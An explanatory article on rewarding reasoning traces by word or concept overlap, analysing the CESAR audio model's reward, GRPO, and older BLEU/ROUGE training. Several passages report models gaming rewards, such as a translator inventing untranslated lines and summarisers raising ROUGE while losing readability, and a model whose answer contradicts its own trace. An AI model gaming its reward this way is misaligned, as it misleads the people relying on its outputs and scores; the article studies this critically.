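# Word and concept overlap as a reward for reasoning that matches its question and answer

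## Rewards for reasoning and measures of word overlap

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers teach models to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model, called the "policy", produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an update to the network makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

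When a question has a known correct answer, the simplest reward depends only on whether the model's final answer matches it. A model can then earn the full reward for a right answer even if its reasoning trace is about something else or argues for a different option. One remedy that takes little computation is to count the words or concepts that the trace shares with the question and with the answer, and add that score to the reward. CESAR, a model that answers questions about audio recordings, learns from a reward of this kind. The usual alternative is a second trained model that grades each trace, which takes more computing time and introduces its own errors. A word count is fast and anyone can inspect it, but that doesn't establish that traces with more shared words contain better reasoning.

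### From scores to updates

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this training. One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. A scoring rule gives each output i a reward, rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rᵢ.
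4. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. This gives the advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. The division is optional: *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops it because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.
5. An update raises the probability of the outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the outputs with negative ones. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from moving a probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

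If a group of four outputs has two right answers and two wrong ones, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing about the question from the group. Adding an overlap score to the reward can separate outputs that the answer check treats as equal. If the score adds 0.4 to one of the right outputs, 0.2 to the other and nothing to the wrong ones, the mean rises to 0.65, and the advantages before division by the standard deviation are +0.75, +0.55, −0.65 and −0.65.

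When the reward comes only at the end of an output, GRPO gives every token in that output the same advantage. A correct answer therefore reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any nonsensical steps. On a question with four options, a random guess is correct a quarter of the time, and it then receives the same reward as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, calculated how much this matters on average. Let p be the share of outputs with a correct trace, α the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the chance of a right answer after an incorrect one. As the group grows, the average advantage tends to (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct traces and −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.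 Training therefore favours correct traces as long as α exceeds β, even though the reward is computed without checking the traces.

Some made-up numbers show how often incorrect reasoning can still be reinforced. With p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, correct traces have an average advantage of about +0.72 and incorrect ones about −0.48. But any trace that leads to the right answer receives +0.92, whether or not the trace is correct, and a third of the outputs that the update reinforces contain an incorrect trace. The theorem also depends on the assumption that α exceeds β. Guessable questions raise β. If a model settles on its answer without regard to its trace, α and β are equal, so correct reasoning has an average advantage of zero and the theorem does not apply.

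The same study has some evidence that the average effect is real, at least in mathematics. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, which counts a question as solved if any of K attempts ends in the right answer. Wen and colleagues instead used CoT-Pass@K, which also requires a correct trace, to compare a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version did better at every K up to 1,024. This finding depends to some extent on the 8-billion-parameter model that judged the traces, though its reliability was checked manually.

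A process reward model, a trained network that scores each step, rewards the trace more directly. *DeepSeekMath* also tried one and found that GRPO did better with step scores than with a single score at the end. But the policy can learn to fool a trained scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because the company DeepSeek-AI had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining them also takes computing power and complicates the process. These problems make a fixed rule that takes at least some account of the trace appealing.

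### Four properties of a trace

"Good reasoning" can mean several things, and a reward may capture only one of them. Suppose the question is how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:40, and the options are 70, 80, 90 and 100 minutes.

A trace is on topic if it deals with the question. "The train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:40, so we need the length of the journey" is on topic, even though it doesn't calculate anything.

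A trace agrees with the answer if it reaches the answer the model then gives, even if both are wrong. For example, a trace that wrongly arrives at 80 minutes agrees with the answer "80 minutes".

A trace is valid if its steps support its conclusion. For example, a trace might say that 14:10 to 15:10 is 60 minutes, 15:10 to 15:40 is another 30, and the total is 90. If the model then answers "80", the trace is valid but disagrees with the answer.

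The last property is that the trace produced the answer. A model that has learned to choose the third option after any trace could write the valid sum above, choose the third option, and be right. Nothing in the response would show that the trace had no effect on the choice.

An overlap score can roughly measure whether a trace is on topic, since a text about a train and two clock times will share words with a question about them. It can partly measure whether the trace agrees with the answer. A trace that concludes "90 minutes" will normally contain those words, but so will a trace that considers 90 minutes and rejects it. The score cannot measure validity, which depends on how the statements relate to one another, because counting shared words discards those relations. Comparing finished texts also cannot show whether the trace produced the answer, even if a careful human reads them. Testing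 that requires an intervention, such as altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. The judge that Wen and colleagues used has the same limit, since it checks whether a trace is correct but not whether the model relied on it.

### How to count shared words

The simplest measure treats two texts as sets of distinct words, A and B, and counts the words they share, |A ∩ B|. Long texts share more words by chance, so people usually divide this count by some measure of size, such as the size of the smaller set. Jaccard similarity divides by the number of distinct words in the two texts together, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

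Word-level F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which stays low unless both are high. Precision is the share of the first text's words that appear in the second, and recall is the share of the second text's words that appear in the first. F1 generally counts a repeated word as many times as it matches, whereas a set-based measure counts it once.

The choice of divisor greatly affects the score when a long trace is compared with a short answer. If a trace of 200 distinct words contains all five words of an answer, dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set gives 1.0, while Jaccard gives 0.025 and F1 about 0.05.

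How the text is prepared matters just as much. The table shows the scores for "The dogs are barking loudly near a car" and "A dog barks near the automobile", with each row adding a preparation step to those above it.

| Preparation | Shared words | Shared ÷ smaller set | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (near) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Lower-casing | 3 (the, near, a) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
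| Removing the stop words "the", "a", "are" | 1 (near) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Stemming | 3 (dog, bark, near) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Synonym list (car = automobile) | 4 (dog, bark, near, car) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Lower-casing raises the scores only because it matches "the" and "a", which have nothing to do with dogs or cars. Removing stop words, the very common words that carry little content, reverses that gain. Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "barking" matches "barks", and the synonym list adds the last match. Together, these steps raise the Jaccard similarity of the same sentences from 0.08 to 0.80. A description of an overlap reward is therefore incomplete if it leaves out how the text is prepared.

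Systems also differ in what they count as a concept. In some, a concept is just a word. In others, it is a normalised term, meaning a word or phrase after stemming and the merging of synonyms. It can also be an entry in a knowledge base, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" point to the same record. Using a knowledge base catches matches that no stemmer would find, but it needs a program to link phrases to records, and that program will make some mistakes.

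BLEU, one of two older measures that take account of word order, was devised to evaluate machine translation. It compares an output with one or more reference texts, usually translations by people. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes the precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it occurs in a reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), where the wₙ are weights and BP is a brevity penalty. BP is 1 when the output's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, so an output half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score.

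ROUGE is a family of measures for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-2 is the share of two-word sequences in the reference summary that also appear in the summary being evaluated. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text to get precision and recall, then combines them into an F score.

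After lower-casing, the sentences about the dogs share three words, but no two of them appear in the same order in both sentences. The longest common subsequence is therefore one word long, and ROUGE-L is 0.14, compared with 0.43 for F1. The sentences also share no two-word sequence, so BLEU is zero unless one smooths the counts, as Chang and colleagues did.

### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

Researchers used overlap measures as rewards well before reasoning models existed. Developers at the time trained translation and summarisation systems to predict the next word of a human-written text, then scored their whole outputs with BLEU or ROUGE. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained systems on the score itself. Ordinary training cannot do this because BLEU changes in jumps as words change, which makes it non-differentiable, so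 they used reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. Their method, MIXER, started with a conventionally trained model and gradually shifted to training on a BLEU or ROUGE-2 reward. It beat the baselines in summarisation, translation and image captioning when every system generated text greedily, choosing the most likely word at each step.

BLEU is an imperfect reward because its designers meant it to score a whole body of translations, whereas a reward has to score single sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, so Google's team used a variant called GLEU and combined that reward with ordinary next-word training.

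The clearest warning about rewarding word overlap comes from summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model on next-word prediction, one on a ROUGE reward alone and one on a mixture of the two. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 score (the version that counts single words), with 41.16 against 39.87 for the mixture and 38.30 for next-word training. But according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human readers gave the reward-only summaries 4.18 for readability, against 6.76 for next-word training and 7.04 for the mixture, and also ranked them last for relevance. Paulus and colleagues had expected this kind of result. They noted that a system can score higher on such a metric without becoming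 more readable or more relevant, and used the mixed objective as a remedy.

Other researchers changed the reward. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added scores for covering the important content and for saying only what follows logically from the source, and the combination beat ROUGE alone. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) objected that BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and gives many different translations the same score, so it provides little guidance for improving the model. Their reward, SIMILE, turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how closely the two lists align. On German-to-English translation, training on SIMILE raised BLEU more than training on BLEU itself did. Next-word training scored 27.52 BLEU, further training on BLEU reached 27.92, and training on SIMILE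 reached 28.56. Human raters also preferred SIMILE's translations in three of four languages. In Turkish, where the starting model was weakest, the SIMILE-trained model repeated itself. The similarity score could also be exploited easily. In early trials nothing stopped the model from writing long sentences full of repeated words, so the team had to add a length penalty.

Some researchers doubted that the reward caused the gains. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) pointed out that the training samples come from the model itself, so they consist mostly of words to which it already gives high probability. On that view, training largely makes those words even more probable. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported counter-evidence that the choice of reward does matter. This dispute is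 a good reason to include a control run with an uninformative reward in any study of this sort.

Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that semantic metrics considerably reduced the reward hacking that word-overlap metrics had caused, and that reward models trained on human preferences then became the standard source of scores for language models.

Reasoning models brought simple rule-based rewards back into favor. DeepSeek-AI trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, using only answer checks and a format check. The model's reasoning traces mixed English with Chinese, so for the full R1 the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. This reward, a word count applied directly to the trace, made the traces easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks.

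Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a GRPO reward. With five model-written references per prompt, BLEU agreed with human preferences between two chatbot responses 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer response. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and averaged its scores on four tests of instruction following. The average rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with the reward model. Random rewards raised it only to 35.3, so the content of the reward clearly mattered in this case. On Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU led to a slightly higher average than the reward model (32.2 to 31.6), but training the model to imitate the reference texts led to a higher one than either, at 33.2.

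This is decent evidence that overlap can train a model to follow instructions, but it carries over poorly to reasoning. BLEU had low agreement with reward models on mathematics and reasoning prompts, probably because equivalent expressions can be written differently. Experiments that made the model reason before it responded did not give strong results.

Learned rewards can also fail. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that told strong subtitle translations from weak ones with 99.5% accuracy, but the translator learned to raise its reward by translating lines that were not in the source. *RIVAL* then retrained the reward model as the translator changed, and had it predict BLEU scores as well to keep the training stable. By contrast, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rejected BLEU as too superficial for a system that writes peer reviews,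 and language-model judges as too inconsistent. It used a model that scores how closely two texts match in meaning.

In the translation and summarisation work, the policy wrote one of the two texts and the other was a stored reference. When a reward compares a trace with the model's own answer, the policy writes both texts and can raise the overlap by changing either one.

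## CESAR: an audio model rewarded for overlap with question and answer

CESAR, short for "Consistent, Effective and Scalable Audio Reasoners", is trained with a reward of this last kind. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Amazon, built the model and described it in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, which they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Concept overlap is only one of the five parts of CESAR's reward, so the model's overall results are weak evidence about the effect of overlap by itself.

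### Why reasoning lowered the scores of an audio model

The team started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts text, audio, images and video. They tested it on MMAU Test-mini, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and environmental sounds. The model got 68.6% right when it answered immediately, but only 65.2% when it wrote a reasoning trace first. Longer traces lowered the score further, by about half a percentage point per extra token in a linear fit, and at worst the model got less than a third of its original score.

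Fan and colleagues call this pattern "test-time inverse scaling". They argue that the model reasons badly because it was never trained to reason well, and that its errors accumulate as the trace gets longer. That probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. A third of 68.6% is about 23%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that reasons badly but always picks one of the options shouldn't do worse than chance, so some of the drop probably comes from answers that match no option. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B worked out the order of four sounds correctly but was marked wrong because it wrote "light switch click click" instead of "light switch clicking".

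Other examples do show faulty reasoning. One question asked whether a speaker was a man, a woman, a child or a robot. The model wrote that the voice was male, added that "man" was not among the options, and answered "robot".

The example that best explains the consistency reward comes from Ke-Omni-R, which other researchers trained from the same base model using GRPO with only answer and format checks. For a question about how many times a telephone rings, the model's reasoning correctly counted three rings, but its final answer was "2". An answer check already penalises this output because the answer is wrong. It misses a mismatch between reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

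### The five parts of the reward

CESAR writes its trace t between one pair of tags and its answer ŷ between another. The total reward for an output is

R = 5·R_accuracy + R_format + R_consistency + R_keywords + R_length

R_accuracy is 1 if the answer is the correct option and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if both pairs of tags are in place. Fixed rules compute all five parts, and the team's conference slides, *CESAR* (2026), stress that no language model acts as a judge.

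The consistency reward adds an answer term to a question term:

R_consistency = Sim(t, ŷ) + Sim(t, Q)

Here Q is the question together with its answer options. Both terms use the same measure of overlap:

Sim(x, y) = (number of concepts that x and y share) ÷ (number of concepts in whichever text has more)

If a trace contains 30 distinct concepts, the question and options contain 20, and the two share 12, the question term is 12/30, or 0.4. Dividing by the larger set keeps each term between 0 and 1. It also tends to keep the answer term small, because a trace usually contains many more concepts than an answer does.

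The answer term uses the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. The correct answer affects the total only through R_accuracy.

Fan and colleagues call the measure "semantic similarity", but they implement it as concept overlap, "e.g., via overlapped words". They don't say whether they removed stop words, reduced words to their stems or merged synonyms. These choices can greatly change an overlap score, so readers can't reproduce the reward from the paper alone.

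The team says that the answer term keeps a trace from drifting away from its conclusion, and that the question term discourages digressions and invented details. A word count could plausibly do both. But counting shared words doesn't measure validity, so it can't separate traces that derive a correct answer through valid steps from those that reach it by accident, although the paper claims that it does.

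The keyword reward is a separate component that checks the trace against three fixed lists, regardless of the question or answer.

| List | Intended to encourage | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Ordering steps, comparing and eliminating options | "first", "step 1", "rather than", "considering the options", "the best fit" |
| Logic | Premises, deductions and use of evidence | "given", "since", "therefore", "suggests", "as evidenced by" |
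| Domain | Audio vocabulary | "pitch", "timbre", "siren", "moo", "chord", "whisper" |

A program searches for exact phrases and some flexible patterns, such as numbered lists, and adds to the score for each entry it finds. The domain entries have their own weights. The program checks only whether an entry is present, so "therefore" earns the same credit between two unrelated statements as in a sound deduction. The keyword and consistency rewards can also credit the same word. If a question asks about a chord, writing "chord" in the trace increases both the keyword score and the overlap with the question.

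The last part, which the paper calls the "overthinking penalty", favours short traces:

R_length = 1 − |t|/256

A trace of 40 tokens scores 0.84 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.61. The overlap score also often falls as traces get longer, because unmatched words add to the larger set.

A correct answer earns 5 points, while consistency and length together earn at most 3, so those two rewards can't lift a wrong answer above a right one if both outputs have the correct format. The keyword reward might, because its formula adds up every entry found and has no upper limit. Elsewhere in the paper, Fan and colleagues say that they normalised each reward to a range of 0 to 1, but they don't explain how, and the consistency formula as printed can reach 2. It is therefore unclear how much weight the keyword reward had relative to the consistency reward during training.

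For each question, the policy generates eight outputs. CESAR's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. When the eight answers are all right or all wrong, the other parts of the reward determine which outputs the update reinforces. The team suspects that the model therefore improves its accuracy first and refines its traces once accuracy levels off.

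### Training data and the choice of baseline

Fan and colleagues trained CESAR on AVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about videos. They enlarged it by rewording the questions with templates while keeping the correct answers. For example, "What are the main sources of sound in this video?" could become a question about which of the options occurs most often. Those two questions won't always have the same answer, so the rewording may have introduced errors. The final training run took about 61 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

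CESAR's main baseline is Ke-Omni-R, which has the same base model, training algorithm and prompt. CESAR's training code builds on Ke-Omni-R's, and the team kept the main training settings the same. They called Ke-Omni-R "the perfect control group".

The training data were different, however. The model page for *Ke-Omni-R* lists 10,000 training samples, 5,000 from AVQA and 5,000 from MusicBench, a music dataset. Fan and colleagues mention MusicBench in one appendix but write in another that the two models shared the same training data. *AudioRSI* (2026), a later project that trains the same base model to critique its own reasoning, also describes Ke-Omni-R as trained on the same AVQA data. The model page is the better authority because it comes from the developers who chose the data.

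### How the full method performed

With all five parts of the reward and the reworded questions, CESAR scored 77.1% on MMAU Test-mini, compared with 74.6% for Ke-Omni-R and 71.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google. CESAR did best with short traces of about 35 to 40 tokens. The team also tested it on four other question sets, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers on each.

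| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Ke-Omni-R | CESAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU Test-mini | 1,000 | 65.2 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| MMAU, full test set | about 9,000 | 64.2 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| MMSU (spoken language) | 5,000 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| MMAR (longer, mixed recordings) | 1,000 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| MMAU-Pro (varied real-world audio) | 5,305 | 49.1 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

CESAR leads Ke-Omni-R by roughly two points on every test. On the full MMAU set, the lead amounts to about 170 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. But on MMAU-Pro's questions about where sounds come from in space, CESAR scored 40.6% and Ke-Omni-R 49.2%.

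One of the largest gains came on an MMSU task that asks which written sentence correctly transcribes a recording. CESAR got 90.8% right, compared with 72.5% for Ke-Omni-R and 59.6% for the base model. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to reason also improves a model's perception of audio. Another possible explanation is the question term, which rewards traces that repeat the wording of the options. Writing out the candidate sentences might help a model compare them with the recording. The paper has no experiment that could separate these explanations.

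Accuracy doesn't show whether the traces themselves got better, so the team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio and a group of people compare them. GPT-4o Audio received the recording, the question, the options, the correct answer and a trace from each of two models, and had to choose the better reasoning. With ties split equally, it chose CESAR over the base model in 76.4% of comparisons and over Ke-Omni-R in 63.9%. The team instructed it to focus on the reasoning, but showing it the correct answer may still have biased its choices towards the model that was right more often.

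The human evaluation is stronger evidence. Three expert raters compared each pair of outputs for all 1,000 questions in MMAU Test-mini. They could listen to the recording, but they didn't know the official answer or which model had written which trace. The instructions asked them to consider four things:

- whether the model had understood the audio
- whether its logic held together
- whether the explanation was clear
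- whether the reasoning agreed with the answer

By majority vote, the raters preferred CESAR to Ke-Omni-R on 63.1% of questions and Ke-Omni-R to CESAR on 14.8%, with no majority preference on the rest. Counted individually, the votes favored CESAR by a narrower margin, 58.5% to 25.8%. Against the base model, CESAR won 88.6% of the majority votes.

This is good evidence that people prefer the traces of the full method. It is much weaker evidence about concept overlap, because the raters never saw traces from a model trained with the consistency reward alone. They also gave one overall verdict per pair, so they did not separately rate agreement between reasoning and answer.

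Other parts of the reward could easily have swayed the raters. CESAR's sample traces contain phrases from the keyword lists, such as "considering the options" and "fits the description best", which can make a trace look more orderly whether or not the reasoning is sound. The length penalty also discourages rambling, which appears in one of Ke-Omni-R's sample traces. Removing the penalty lowered the judge model's preference for CESAR over Ke-Omni-R only from 63.9% to 61.7%, which suggests that the penalty had a modest effect.

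The raters' preference for CESAR was also weaker on counting questions, like the one in the telephone example. The percentages for that category correspond to 12 wins for CESAR, 9 for Ke-Omni-R and 8 ties.

### What adding the consistency reward changed

The paper comes closest to isolating the consistency reward in an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds parts of a system to see how much each one matters. This one adds one component at a time, and its table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMAU Test-mini, both when the model reasons first and when it answers directly.

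| Version | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Ke-Omni-R (accuracy and format rewards) | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Consistency reward added | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Keyword reward added | 76.2 | 74.8 |
| Reworded questions added | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Length penalty added (full CESAR) | 77.1 | 73.7 |

With reasoning, the model gains 11.9 points over the base model, and 9.4 of them come from reinforcement learning on answers and format. The consistency reward adds 0.6 points and the keyword reward adds 1.0.

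Fan and colleagues describe the loss from removing the consistency reward as significant, but 0.6 points is six questions out of 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that on 100 of the questions only one of the two models was right. If a coin toss had decided which one each time, a gap of six or more would still appear about 60% of the time. The paper gives no error bars and reports one score per version, so readers can't tell how much the result would change if the team trained the same version again.

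The scores are more uncertain because the team tested each version with a range of limits on trace length and reported its best result. This didn't obviously favour CESAR, since every version was treated the same way. But the choice of limit affects the score about as much as the consistency reward appears to. In the team's plot, Ke-Omni-R's score ranges from about 73.8% to 74.6% as the limit changes, with no further training.

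The reward weights also affect the score. In a separate test of the full method, Fan and colleagues changed the weight on accuracy and left the others at 1. CESAR scored 76.0% with a weight of 1, 77.1% with 5 and 76.2% with 10. They conclude that the framework is fairly robust, which is reasonable because the method beats its baseline by 2.5 points. But a difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the variation in this test, and they didn't run a similar test on the weight of the consistency reward.

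The step from Ke-Omni-R to the next version changes both the reward and the training data, which further complicates the comparison. The change in data may have affected the results, since the model with the consistency reward got five more questions right on environmental sounds and five more on speech, but four fewer on music. If training on MusicBench helped Ke-Omni-R with music, the comparison understates the benefit of the consistency reward.

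*AudioRSI* reports a result that makes that explanation less certain. Another outcome-only model with the same base, trained on AVQA without MusicBench data, scored 51.5% on MMAR's music questions, compared with 47.1% for Ke-Omni-R. Music training data therefore doesn't guarantee a better music score, and the mixed data could have helped or hurt the baseline.

A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same AVQA questions for the same number of steps, one with the consistency reward and one without. A third model, trained with a random score in place of the overlap, would show whether the content of the reward mattered, as random rewards did in the BLEU experiments on instruction following.

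Adding the consistency reward raised the model's score with reasoning but lowered its score without reasoning from 74.5% to 74.0%. The reward may have improved the reasoning traces, or the model's use of them, without improving its underlying grasp of audio, which would fit a reward that acts on the trace. But the drop is only five questions, so it could just as easily be chance.

The benefit of reasoning grew partly because direct answers got worse. Adding the consistency reward widened the gap between the two modes from 0.1 points to 1.2, and nearly half of that change came from a fall in the direct-answer score. The length penalty widened the gap from 1.5 points to 3.4. The team presents this as evidence that the model had learned when to reason more carefully, but 1.3 points of the 1.9-point change came from worse direct answers.

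The team measured the effect of adding the consistency reward to the accuracy and format rewards, but never of removing it from the full method, so the ablation doesn't show how much it contributes there. It might contribute more alongside the keyword reward, or it might contribute nothing because the two can reward some of the same words. The team also never trained a model with only the answer term or only the question term, so the 0.6 points could have come from either one.

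### The missing test for reward hacking

Fan and colleagues recognise that a model might exploit the reward without learning to reason. They respond that CESAR does well on tests whose recordings and questions are not in its training data, and that the judge model preferred its reasoning. Both points are evidence against outright reward hacking, but they don't rule out a milder form, in which the traces gain extra words from the options and keyword lists while other parts of the training improve the answers.

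The data needed to check this would be simple to collect. The paper plots accuracy during training but not the overlap scores, so readers can't tell whether the answer and question terms rose together or one accounted for most of the increase. It also doesn't report how much of CESAR's wording comes from the question and its options, or how that changed from the base model.

The most direct test of the consistency reward would be to count how often a model's answer contradicts its own trace, before and after training. Fan and colleagues write that the reward "explicitly prevents such disconnects", but they support this with a few chosen examples and don't report how often contradictions occur in CESAR or Ke-Omni-R. The human raters saw both models' traces and answers for all 1,000 questions, so one more item on their form would have provided these rates.

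## What the CESAR formula scores high and low

Fan and colleagues published their formula and a set of example traces but no overlap scores for those traces, so the scores below are hand calculations. They depend on what counts as a concept. The paper's only guidance on this is "e.g., via overlapped words", so the training code may have produced different numbers.

The calculations count each distinct word once, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and treat a hyphenated word as one word. Different forms of a word, such as "ring" and "rings", count separately, as do "three" and "3". The calculations exclude articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns, question words, forms of "be" and "do", and the words "could", "then" and "not". All other words count, including "given" and "considering".

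### The telephone and the military parade

The telephone question is how many times the telephone rings in the audio, and the options are 2, 4, 5 and 3. The formula counts nine words: "many", "times", "telephone", "ring", "audio" and the four digits.

There are three rings in Ke-Omni-R's trace, but its answer is 2. The formula uses nine words from the trace (telephone, rings, three, times, indicated, distinct, ring, sounds and audio). Four of them are in the question, so the question term is 4/9, or 0.44. The answer term is zero because the trace does not contain "2".

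CESAR's trace also has three rings, and its answer is 3. The trace has ten words that count (considering, options, telephone, rings, three, times, audio, clearly, shows and distinct), and three of them are in the question, so the question term is 0.30. The answer term is again zero, because the trace uses the word "three" and the option is the digit 3. The output that contradicts itself therefore gets the higher consistency reward. The next table shows how much this result depends on the word list.

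| Preparation | CESAR (three rings, answer 3) | Ke-Omni-R (three rings, answer 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All words count | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Word list above | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| "three" also matches "3" | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| "rings" also matches "ring" | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Matching numerals gives the two answers different scores on the answer term, but the contradictory output still scores higher overall because it shares more words with the question. CESAR's output scores higher, by 0.04, only when the matching also ignores word endings.

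If the recording had contained two rings, the same output would have earned the full five points for accuracy despite its trace. The consistency reward is meant to catch this case. Without numeral matching, the answer term would have been zero both for that trace and for a trace with the correct count, "two".

In the parade example, the model has to choose between a quiet library, a heated argument that turns violent, a military parade with a marching band, and a gentle breeze in the trees. CESAR's trace mentions marching, music and shouting, names all four options in shortened form, and gives the parade as the answer. The trace has 22 words that count, including all four content words of the right answer (military, parade, marching and band), so the answer term is 4/22, or 0.18. With the same trace, any of the three wrong answers would have matched two words and scored 0.09.

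The formula favours the right answer here, but any option named in the trace can get half of that answer's score. Without the sentence that lists the options, the answer term would be 0.27 for the parade and zero for the argument. Listing the options raises the question term from 0.24 to 0.50, which more than offsets the drop in the answer term, so the total rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The reward therefore encourages listing the options, even though this makes the answer term less sensitive to which answer is given.

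On the same question, the base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, described the audio as "chaotic noise", listed the options in the same words as CESAR, and argued for the heated argument. Its trace shares two words with that option (heated and argument) and two with the correct one (military and parade). If the model had argued for the heated argument but answered "a military parade", it would have received the full accuracy reward without losing any consistency reward. The tie would break if a stemmer matched "escalation" with "escalating", or if the trace omitted the list of options, as the shortened version in the paper's main text does.

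The paper prints seven pairs of outputs to contrast good reasoning with bad. It abridges one trace in a pair about a musical chord, which leaves six pairs to score. In each, CESAR's answer is right and the other answer is marked wrong.

| Question | CESAR | Other output | What is wrong with the other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | 0.31 | 0.45 | Claims that "man" is not an option |
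| What kind of event is it? | 0.68 | 0.46 | Takes a parade for a violent argument |
| In what order do the sounds occur? | 0.94 | 1.31 | Right order, but miscopies the option |
| How often does the telephone ring? | 0.30 | 0.44 | Contradicts its own trace |
| Which famous person is linked to the animal? | 0.63 | 0.29 | Invents a link between Hemingway and pigs |
| Is the person laughing or crying? | 0.29 | 0.08 | Talks itself out of the right answer |

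CESAR's output scores higher in three of the six pairs. The question about the order of sounds shouldn't count against the formula, because the base model reasoned correctly and made a mistake only in copying the option. In two of the other five pairs, the faulty reasoning still scores higher. Six hand-picked pairs can't give an error rate for training, where GRPO compares eight outputs from the same model. But they show that the formula can give the faulty trace a higher score on ordinary questions, even when no one designed the trace to score well.

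### Which trace scores highest

The paper does not work out which trace would earn the most, but this can be derived from the formula in a few lines. Let *a* be the number of concepts in the answer and *q* the number in the question and its options together. The answer is one of the options, so all of its concepts are among the *q*. Consider a trace of *n* concepts that includes the whole answer and uses only words from the question and options, so *n* is between *a* and *q*.

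The trace shares all a of the answer's concepts, and the trace is the larger of the two sets, so the answer term is a/n. It shares all n of its own concepts with the question, which is now the larger set, so the question term is n/q. The consistency reward is the sum:

S(n) = a/n + n/q

The second derivative, 2a/n³, is positive, so the function is convex and its highest value is at an end of the range. At n = a, the trace is just the answer, and at n = q, it contains every word of the question and its options. S is 1 + a/q in both cases. The lowest point is in between, at n = √(aq).

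No other trace does better. A trace with fewer concepts than the answer scores at most n/a + n/q, and a trace with more concepts than the question scores at most (a + q)/n. Both are below 1 + a/q. The score could reach 2 only if the answer contained every concept in the question and the other options, which cannot happen in ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The next table shows this for a one-word answer (a = 1) and a question whose text and options contain 16 concepts (q = 16). "New" words appear in neither the question nor the options.

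| Trace | Answer term | Question term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
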